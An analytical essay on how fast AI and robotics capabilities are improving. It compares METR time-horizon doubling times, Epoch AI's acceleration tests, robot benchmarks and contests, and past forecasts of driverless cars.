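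If the time horizon doubles with every five points, the two rates correspond to doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. These agree well with METR's series, but much of the agreement is to be expected, because the five-point rule comes from comparing the same models on both measures.

OpenAI's figure is only a sixth higher than Epoch AI's, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its competitors. A company catching up can improve faster than the field's best model, so Anthropic's pace may be a poor guide to the pace of the frontier.

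### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A line that bends upwards may fit past data well only because it has more freedom to bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. The researchers used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several mathematics tests
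- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs that classify data.

They fitted eight kinds of curve to each. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. The second used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The third was a line that could bend at one date. Four others curved upwards gradually, and the last was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

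For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of models released over the next six months. They recorded the error, added the next model to the data and repeated this until the data ran out. They also ran versions of the test that kept frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions.

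For the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The LessWrong essay's change from threefold to tenfold growth a year fits this, since it means about 2.1 times as many doublings per year. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so a single straight line would already have meant exponential growth, and the steeper line for reasoning models means that the doubling time became shorter.

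The test is much better at detecting a change of pace than at identifying the curve's shape. When the researchers dropped single observations, several other curves sometimes did better than the pair of lines. Two lines imply that the pace changes once and then stays constant, while a hyperbola implies that it keeps rising without limit. Todd reports an argument for hyperbolic growth, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should need few new skills for a project of several months. Epoch AI's data don't rule out such growth, but a forecaster who chooses the hyperbola is relying more on this argument than on the data.

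WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's conditions are unusual, because models get five attempts to submit working code and may not use external tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

### Why automatically checkable tasks may be favoured

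Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can quickly score thousands of solutions to an equation or a coding exercise, but nobody can quickly score the choice of a new research direction. Newsroom America says this is why the method has helped so much with mathematics and coding and is harder to apply elsewhere. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check, because its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics.

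Automatic checking alone isn't enough to speed up progress. A program can score WeirdML too, yet the rate of progress on it stayed constant. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, a skill improves faster when companies train for it under similar conditions, and automatic checking only makes that training easier. A company could then speed up progress on a neglected skill by training for it, if it found a way to score attempts.

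METR's original tasks share other features that may favour AI. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: programs score every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the horizon is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts much of the criticism and has found that models perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

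This evidence shows that the horizon overstates what models can do in ordinary jobs, but not that it overstates how fast they are improving. If the overstatement is a constant factor, models reach each milestone in real work a fixed time later than they do on the tests. But if the horizon doubles every eight months in real work and every four months on the tests, the factor doubles every eight months and the delay keeps growing.

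### METR's comparison across nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR examined whether other fields showed the same growth as software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The researchers used nine existing benchmarks for which they could estimate how long the tasks take humans and find published scores, and ran no new experiments on the models.

When the researchers had scores for separate tasks or difficulty levels, they fitted the usual curve relating success to the time humans take. When they had only an overall score, they assumed that each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8, as in METR's own data, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. For multiple-choice tests, they allowed for lucky guesses.

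On METR's own tasks, most results from this shortcut were within 25% of the original estimates, and all were within a factor of two. The human times were often less reliable. For one set of programming problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated them from his memory of how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews.

AI time horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. METR's original result was therefore typical of such work. The researchers found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

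A time horizon doesn't suit every skill, because longer tasks aren't always harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason.

Every field examined showed exponential growth, but the choice of benchmarks also limits what we can conclude from this. METR points out that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in America.

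### Computer use: far behind, but improving as fast

Visual computer use means operating ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Time horizons on these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. If the gap is fiftyfold, computer use is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. METR also estimates a lag of about two years.

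Models often planned the steps of a computer task correctly but clicked in the wrong place. OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks in the comparison, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined. A better tool for locating buttons might bring a sudden jump in performance instead of steady doublings. METR doubts that clicking is the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark that gives them a page's underlying code.

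If computer use stayed two years behind, it would reach a horizon of about 100 minutes in spring 2027. Even a perfect score on OSWorld couldn't confirm a horizon that long, since people typically need less than two minutes for one of its tasks. Checking the forecast requires computer tasks that take people an hour or more.

METR had only this one group of short-horizon tasks, and it was unsure whether other weak fields would catch up or stagnate. Computer use is encouraging for robotics in one respect, because models improved quickly even though they lacked precision. But a misplaced click does no physical damage, and a program can repeat the attempt thousands of times.

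### Driving: a doubling time of about 20 months

Driving improved more slowly than any other field for which METR gave a trend. METR used reports from drivers of Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving, a system that steers under a person's supervision. A community website collects these reports and gives the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the system stops driving and the person takes over. METR converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

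If the risk of a disengagement is the same in every minute, the chance of avoiding one for t minutes is

e^(−t ÷ k),

where k is the average time between disengagements. The chance is one half when t is 0.69 × k. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 13 minutes and its 99% horizon only 36 seconds. An improvement in k lengthens all of these by the same factor, so on this model the rate of progress doesn't depend on the success rate one chooses.

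Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. The data are rough. Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, and if they start using it in harder conditions as it improves, the reports will understate its progress. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for a comparison. The 20-month figure therefore applies to one company's product and may not hold for driving in general.

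### What the doubling time does to a thousandfold gain

Suppose a driving system needs help once an hour, and its makers want it to need help only once in a thousand hours. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 20 months per doubling, that takes 16.7 years, compared with 3.3 years for a skill that doubles every four months.

| Doubling time | Where METR observed it | Growth in one year | Time for ten doublings |
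|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Software since 2024 | 8 times | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | Software since 2019 | 3.3 times | 5.8 years |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving system | 1.5 times | 16.7 years |

Both skills in the example grow exponentially and need the same improvement, but one reaches the required level more than 13 years after the other. The slower skill improves by about half in a year. A system that fails once an hour at the start of the year will fail once every hour and a half by the end, and a passenger might not notice much difference. One observer can therefore correctly describe progress as exponential while another finds it disappointing.

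Gains of this size have happened in software, where the horizon METR measures grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR used similar reasoning to suggest that horizons now measured in seconds or minutes could reach days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour working week takes just over ten doublings. The suggestion is therefore plausible if horizons double every four months, but if they double every 20 months, the same growth would take 17 years.

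A slow trend may also speed up, as the software trend did. If a skill doubled every 20 months for five years and every four months after that, ten doublings would take 7.3 years, instead of 16.7 at the slower rate. A long forecast based on today's slow rate therefore assumes that the field won't find an equivalent of reasoning models.

### Whether general abilities are advancing slowly

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many people who worry about AI takeover now fear it within a few years rather than perhaps a decade. The magazine calls METR's assessment of Anthropic the most influential new evidence. That assessment mainly concerns well-specified tests, so how much it supports these fears depends on how quickly AI is improving at everything else.

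A claim that general abilities advance slowly can mean that they are weak, that they are improving slowly, or that they are unreliable. These are easy to confuse because all three show up as failures. Telling them apart requires results for the same kind of work at several dates and success rates.

Much of the evidence is about how capable models are at a given time, not how fast they are improving. It shows real gaps in the range of tasks they do well. Models failed to design useful tests for METR and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants.

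OpenAI has published data on work inside the company, which is messier than a benchmark. Its *Research acceleration* reports that in October, AI agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved starting one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The lowest of these rates was for a programming activity, so the uneven results don't simply reflect a divide between coding and judgement.

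OpenAI also compared success rates in March and October for tasks of different lengths. The first two rows below give its figures. The other two are rough estimates, made by treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and drawing METR's type of curve through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
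| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The task length at 50% success is far below METR's but grows nearly as fast. At 80% success, it grows almost as slowly as Tesla's. Success rates on longer tasks rose so much that success depended less on task length in October, which made the curve flatter. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length than a steeper curve with the same 50% point.

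The 80% row is much less certain, because it extrapolates to success rates well above any in the data. A rounding error of half a percentage point in October's 35% could change the row's doubling time to 13 months or 34 months. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate progress.

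Naam examined the same company's data and found an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools, so it agrees with the table partly by luck. The adjustment is important because even a perfect model can't exceed 80% if a fifth of all requests are too unclear for anyone to carry out.

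Naam calculates that forecasts based on the ECI and METR's horizon are 33 times too high for OpenAI's real tasks at 80% success, and 41 times too high for Google's. Some of this gap was predictable, because METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

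He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The table supports his claim about reliable work, but it doesn't support a general claim of slow progress, since agents became much better at long tasks over the same months, though they don't yet complete them reliably.

A 33-fold gain takes about five doublings. At the 19-month doubling time for 80% success, OpenAI's agents would need about eight years to reach the level that the benchmark forecasts already assign to them. If the doubling time for 80% success fell to match the one for 50% success, they would need about two years.

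## Robots under test

METR could estimate a doubling time for Tesla's driving system because drivers kept reporting the same measure, the distance between disengagements, as the system changed. Hardly anyone has kept such a record for robots that handle objects. Most evidence about those robots comes from simulations, laboratory trials, contests and company videos.

### What each kind of test can show

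An examiner can store a language test as a list of questions and answers, but testing a robot requires a simulator or a real robot. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the robotics newsletter It Can Think, explains that a robot's small errors add up and change the situation it faces next. A good control program has to compensate for these errors, and a stored recording can't test whether it does because the recording doesn't react to what the robot does.

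A simulator is software that calculates how a robot's movements change a virtual scene. It can repeat a task many times without anyone resetting the scene by hand. Its weak point is the physics. *It Can Think* mentions missing noise in sensors and motors, overly tidy scenes, and unreliable calculations of what happens when objects touch, which matters most for manipulation. Developers can also choose among so many simulated benchmarks that they may report only those on which their model does well.

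Laboratory trials involve real friction and real objects, but somebody has to put everything back after each attempt, so trials are often few. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a benchmark its author helped run at Meta, in which a robot had to find any named object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered, and the organisers briefly tested three of them in a real apartment. A few trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds in eight attempts out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 44% to 97%.

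In a public contest, all teams face the same task on the same day, and the judges see hardware and software working together. *It Can Think* suggests this format for a fair comparison of rival humanoids, such as a race to load a dishwasher in a test kitchen. It also suggests that the major companies have too much to lose by competing, so the winner may not be the best robot in existence.

### How a demonstration can flatter a robot

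Company videos can mislead by showing only one lucky attempt, as Newman warns, or by showing a robot that isn't working by itself. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, for instance by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. A teleoperated demonstration is evidence about the robot's body but not about its software. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, and according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), it is fairly clear that people were controlling them.

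Teleoperation is also a common way to train robots. A person guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The robot can then do the task without a person, so teleoperation during training doesn't make a later demonstration misleading.

Editing can hide failures and human help, and speeding up a video hides how slow the robot is. An unedited video can mislead just as much if the company shows only its best run. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes a video from the humanoid maker Figure in which a robot works alone for four minutes and completes 61 actions that combine walking and handling. Suppose the actions succeed or fail independently. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 54% of the time. If each succeeds only 95% of the time, the whole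 sequence succeeds 4% of the time, but a company could still film a perfect run after about two dozen attempts, and viewers couldn't tell that video from one of the more reliable robot.

Task-specific training can also make a robot look more capable than it is. A company can train its model on hundreds of examples of the scene it is going to film. Viewers who see a robot fold a shirt may assume it can also fold trousers, because a person could. Roboticists therefore look at how the demonstration was prepared. Several of them told Understanding AI that the best demonstration at an Nvidia conference in March 2026 was a pair of robot arms putting a phone into its box and taking it out again. They were impressed by the claim of the company behind it, Generalist, that it had prepared for only a few days and hadn't trained the robot in the exhibition hall.

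### Why one benchmark gives 89.4% and another 12.4%

The AI Index from Stanford HAI includes two very different robot scores. The best method on RLBench succeeds 89.4% of the time, while the score from the 2025 household contest, which used the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, was 12.4%.

The reported version of RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as picking up an object, stacking items or operating a simple mechanism. Each method learns from 100 demonstrations per task. BEHAVIOR-1K contains 1,000 household activities, such as making toast, tidying a room and setting a table, based on a survey of what people wanted robots to do. The BEHAVIOR Challenge used 50 tasks and judged teams on all of them together, according to Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*.

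The contest had two scores. Full success requires the robot to meet every goal of the task. The Q-score gives partial credit for the share of goals met, so a robot that puts three of four plates on the table gets 75% on that task but no full success. The winning team had a Q-score of about 26%, of which 12.4 points came from full successes. This means its other attempts met only about 16% of their goals on average, so most of them were evidently not close to succeeding.

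Both benchmarks are simulations. The main text of the AI Index calls BEHAVIOR-1K a simulation benchmark, but the chapter's opening highlights give the result as success in "only 12% of real household tasks". *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) repeats the mistake, presenting the score as the performance of humanoids in real homes. The contest simulated only one maker's robot, the Galaxea R1 Pro, so the score is not an average over humanoids either.

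The two scores therefore don't measure the gap between laboratory and home. Much of the difference could come from task length. If a robot succeeds at each step 89.4% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a chain of 19 steps about 12% of the time. But length is probably not the whole explanation. If each of those steps met one goal, a failed attempt would on average meet nearly a third of the goals, about twice the share that the winning team's failed attempts met. Household tasks may also contain harder steps, or need several steps to meet one goal.

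These results don't show how well the same control programs would work in a real home. Clutter and noisy sensors would make the tasks harder, but gripping could be easier, because the simulator may model contact badly and let objects slip that a real gripper would hold. The 12.4% is good evidence that long household tasks were too hard for the entrants in this simulator, but much weaker evidence of how robots would do in real kitchens.

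### Benjie Holson's fifteen tasks

The best-documented trial with real household objects grew out of *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 tasks that Benjie Holson published in September 2025. Holson, a roboticist who formerly worked at Google X and is now at OpenAI, was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games that year because people want robots to do chores. His list has five groups of tasks, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold level, and he filmed himself doing them.

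Holson chose tasks that he thought would need new techniques. Robots that learn from demonstrations usually had no sense of touch, couldn't measure force at the wrist and had little control over separate fingers. He guessed that they were precise to within one to three centimetres. A robot can fold a towel despite these limits, but Holson expected them to prevent it from spreading peanut butter or turning a key.

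To win a medal, a team had to send him an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot acting autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as he had taken. These rules exclude teleoperation and most editing, but a team could still film many attempts and send only one that succeeded.

On 22 December, about three and a half months later, the start-up Physical Intelligence (PI) published its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The table shows who had demonstrated each task by January 2026.

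| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: PI |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: PI | Turn a sock inside out: PI | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: PI | Make a peanut butter sandwich: PI | Use a key: PI, under easier conditions |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: PI | Peel an orange by hand: nobody |
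| Wet work | Wipe a counter: PI | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: PI | Wash a greasy pan: PI |

Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* gives 11, apparently because it includes peeling an orange. The company's robot peeled one, but Physical Intelligence doesn't count that task because the robot used a tool, which the rules forbid. The robot couldn't do the dress shirt task because its gripper didn't fit inside the sleeve. The key task was easier than Holson had intended, since the robot picked the key up from a table instead of receiving it in its gripper. For some tasks, the company used a robot that couldn't move around.

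Unlike most makers of such videos, Physical Intelligence also published a success rate. The robots completed the tasks in 52% of attempts on average and made 72% of the possible progress. For most tasks, the company had collected less than nine hours of training data. Understanding AI reports that the sock task required 176 successful examples, or around eight hours, and that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, such a robot will need an average of 8 to 19 minutes per success for a job that takes a person one minute.

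The company started with π0.6, its robot foundation model, and trained it further on each task. For comparison, it did the same with an ordinary model for images and text that had not previously been trained to control robots. That model never succeeded and made 9% of the possible progress. A few hours of new data were evidently enough for π0.6 because it had already been trained on other tasks, which is the strongest sign in this episode that robots are acquiring general skills.

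The robots had no force sensors and only simple pincers. Holson learned that a camera close to the fingers can largely replace touch, because its images show the rubber of the gripper bending or the knife pressing into the bread. He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. After the challenge, he thought home robots were at least six years away, down from at least 15.

His surprise doesn't show how fast robots are improving, because he admits he badly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could already do. Physical Intelligence says this was not a focused research project and that most of the work was collecting data. Much of the ability may therefore have existed before anyone set the tasks, in which case the three and a half months mainly measure how long it took someone to try them.

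The skills were also narrow. Holson warns that the robot might fail with another table, different lighting or a different sock. He also says that each step towards a more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, eight hours of data for one sock in one room would become 80 hours for the next step and 800 for the one after.

### The harder list of January 2026

In January, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several require speed, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away or throwing a yo-yo. Others require strength, such as hammering a nail flush with the wood, or a long series of steps, such as frying an egg and sliding it onto a plate unbroken. In one task, the robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door together. The time limit is ten times Holson's own time, which is 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

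Holson also changed the conditions. Some readers had complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge about without cleaning much, so he added a task in which the robot must remove every trace of a ketchup spill. He loosened another condition by dropping the rule about normal speed, because robot companies would not stick to it.

By about the start of September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of these tasks, and none seems to have followed since. Progress may not have stalled, because the difficulty of the two lists is unknown. If the second is much harder than the first, robots could be improving as fast as before without solving any of its tasks. Teams may also have solved tasks without filming them, or had more important work to do than compete for a medal.

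### Running at the World Humanoid Robot Games

The winning time in the 100 metres fell sharply between the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 and the second, held in Beijing in August 2026. The 2025 winner took 21.50 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). In 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds on the opening day, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The same model then ran 8.86 and, in the final, 8.64, as AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports.

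The winning speed rose from 4.7 to 11.6 metres per second in a year. If that growth was exponential, the doubling time was about nine months, less than half that of Tesla's driving system. Two races are weak evidence of a trend, and the growth has to slow soon, because another year at the same pace would give the robots roughly the top speed of a cheetah.

A sprint also rewards engineers for improving speed alone. The phone maker Honor's robot, Lightning, had its legs lengthened by ten centimetres before the Games, according to The Indian Express. Stopping didn't count towards the result, and several runners, including the champion, crashed into the padded barrier behind the finishing line. Some of them gave off sparks, and helpers carried almost all of them away on stretchers.

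Running and dancing don't test the main difficulty of handling objects, which is predicting how the world will react. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all react differently when a robot picks them up, and the pillow and the bag change shape. A robot can dance by repeating rehearsed movements, but unpacking shopping requires different movements each time. People misjudge which tasks are hard for robots because they themselves find backflips much harder than picking up a can.

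The Games included 30 sports and 21 contests set in places such as factories, restaurants and offices, according to CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). Plugging in a cable, for example, requires the robot to see the socket, line up the plug and push with the right force. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Hammering a nail is also one of Holson's unsolved tasks, so two separate tests point to the same weakness.

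These contests could become the missing record if the organisers kept the tasks the same and published success rates each year. Comparisons with 2025 would still be doubtful, because most robots were under remote control then, according to Open's *The Robot Olympics* (2026), while CP24 reports that more than 40% of the 2026 events required full autonomy. A robot could get the same score in both years despite having improved a great deal, because it no longer needed a person to steer it.

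### Whether any robot test supports a doubling time

RoboArena comes closest to a repeated public test of manipulation on real robots. Volunteers have two control programs attempt the same task on a robot arm, usually picking something up and putting it down, and decide which program did better. The organisers use many such comparisons to calculate ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a program rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of their comparisons.

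A robot can win a comparison by failing less badly, so the top-rated robot could be completing 10% of its tasks or 90%. A rise in the top rating therefore can't be converted into a doubling. The data have had problems too. It Can Think reports that some teams volunteered as judges but often failed to complete their assigned comparisons, and RoboArena now marks ratings based on few trials.

The newsletter It Can Think compared RoboArena with two simulated leaderboards, RoboLab-120 and MolmoSpaces, and found no program that dominated all three. Older programs kept their rankings better than old language models do. For example, π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, was still second on RoboLab-120. This might mean that progress is slow, but the newsletter gives two other possible explanations. π0.5 learned from tens of thousands of hours of real robot data, which many newer programs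 lack, and tests like RoboArena may be too easy to separate the best programs. None of the three leaderboards yields a doubling time.

Stanford HAI reports that the success rate on RLBench rose from about 48% in 2022 to nearly 90% in 2025. The failure rate therefore fell from 52% to about 11%, halving roughly every 16 months. This is a respectable pace, but it applies to 18 short tasks in one simulator, with 100 demonstrations of each. It may reflect how well researchers have learned to solve those tasks more than the progress of robots in general.

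Recent announcements suggest that the training data needed for a new task may be falling much faster. Understanding AI reports that in August 2026 Generalist claimed its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration, and that the start-up Skild AI claimed the same for tasks of up to ten minutes. Eight months earlier, Physical Intelligence had used 176 examples for a task involving a sock. But the companies used different tasks, and the sock task may need far more demonstrations than an easier one. A fair comparison would give the same unfamiliar tasks to each year's models and record how often they succeed.

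"Slow" therefore describes robots' current level better than their rate of improvement. Physical Intelligence's robots would have to halve their failure rate between five and six times to fail only once in a hundred attempts at Holson's first tasks. That would take less than two years if each halving takes four months, and more than nine years if each takes 20 months.

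## Robots and driverless vehicles in use

A trial can show that a robot can do a job, but regular use for a paying customer also shows whether it can repeat the job thousands of times at an acceptable cost. Few robots that handle objects are in regular use for paying customers, but driverless cars now carry passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas.

### Fourteen tasks in five stages

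*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. It covered only robots that perceive and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots now in service because they repeat programmed movements or have a human operator. For each task, it assessed the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed compared with a person's, cost, operating constraints, and ability to handle new places and objects.

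| Stage | What it requires | Tasks at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the needed abilities, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
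| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking warehouse items; navigating underwater |

The stages are ordinal, so they don't show how many years separate one from the next. The placings also depend on how strictly the reviewers defined each task. The picking task requires more than 99% reliability, but a laundry robot may take up to ten times as long as a person. The cooking robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which many people would consider a separate skill.

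Warehouse picking is the most advanced of the handling tasks. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't move one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the container. The estimate that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists, not published records.

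Package sorting was one stage short of pilot use. In an uncut video, Figure's humanoid robot sorted parcels for an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Rivière and Denain thought this was good enough for limited use but knew of no site where the robot was in use for sorting.

How well robots fold laundry depends on the item. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Gobano Robotics claimed 99.5% over an 18-hour shift, which adds to the evidence for towels but not for mixed clothes.

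Robots had hardly begun to assemble furniture. One at Berkeley could hold planks in position, but a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles to help the robot grip it.

### What an extra nine is worth

Success rates of 95%, 99% and 99.9% look similar in a video, but the difference determines whether a robot is worth using. If a chore has twenty steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To finish the chore nine times out of ten, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.5% at each step.

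This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that failing at one doesn't change the chance of failing at another, but real steps often aren't independent. If all the failures happen in the same few badly lit kitchens, a robot that averages 95% per step could finish the chore in 95% of attempts. With the same average, it would never finish if every attempt contained exactly one failure. A robot that can notice and correct half of its errors raises its effective rate to 97.5% per step and, if the steps are independent, finishes 60% of the time.

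A warehouse robot that makes 1,000 picks a day fails ten times a day on average at 99% reliability, and once at 99.9%. If a person needs five minutes to deal with each failure, they can look after nine robots in an eight-hour shift at 99% reliability, or 96 at 99.9%.

Reducing failures tenfold takes 3.3 doublings of the average number of picks between failures. That takes about 13 months if the number doubles every four months, and five and a half years if it doubles every 20 months, the doubling time METR found for Tesla's driving system. A visitor would have trouble noticing the improvement. If failures are independent, someone who watches 50 picks has a 61% chance of seeing no failures at 99% reliability, and a 95% chance at 99.9%.

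### Why navigation came first and homes come late

Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also doesn't require a robot to control the force of its grip, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably than skills for handling objects.

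A place that is dangerous for people can still suit a robot. The underwater vehicle Hydrus inspects structures at depths of up to 300 metres, and thousands of autonomous trucks haul material around remote mines. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which work around homes, already form a market of about $10 billion. They too mostly drive about and hardly need to handle anything.

Robots that handle objects started in warehouses, where a company can arrange the shelves and containers to suit the robot. The company can also keep people away from it, as Amazon does with its Vulcan robot. A household can't do either, and people won't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans.

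The Hindustan Times is more hopeful about homes. It expects the first general-purpose robots to do mainly low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, because a commercial robot may have to repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years. Rivière and Denain agree that households can accept slow work and occasional failures. A home robot can therefore be worse at each task than a factory robot, but it needs to do many more tasks in many more places, which has so far been the harder requirement to meet.

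### Driverless cars and the forecasts that failed

Cars drove themselves in demonstrations long before anyone could buy a driverless ride. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey across America while researchers worked the pedals. In 2004 no vehicle managed even eight miles of a desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile race. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and people soon began to predict when driverless cars would arrive.

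| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, around Phoenix |
| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels will carry passengers in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint developer, in 2022 |
| Lyft's John Zimmer, September 2016: most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
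| Tesla's Elon Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |

A forecaster who believed the carmakers in 2016 would have expected driverless cars much too early. To see how a good demonstration could mislead, suppose a car drove 2,000 miles between serious mistakes in 2016, and this distance doubled every year. Suppose also that the car needed to reach 200,000 miles before it could safely carry passengers alone. A 20-mile demonstration in 2016 would have had a 99% chance of finishing without a serious mistake, but the car would still have needed a hundredfold improvement, which would have taken 6.6 years.

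By 2021 the car in the example would drive 64,000 miles between mistakes, 32 times as far as in 2016. It would still not be ready, but it would be in less than two years. A forecaster who counted driverless cars on the road would see almost no progress. In reality, Uber and Lyft had also just given up developing their own, which made it easy to conclude that the technology was decades away.

Use also grew quickly after 2021. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. The forecaster of 2016 had treated a demonstration as if it were a service. In 2021, the forecaster saw few services and wrongly concluded that the technology was making little progress.

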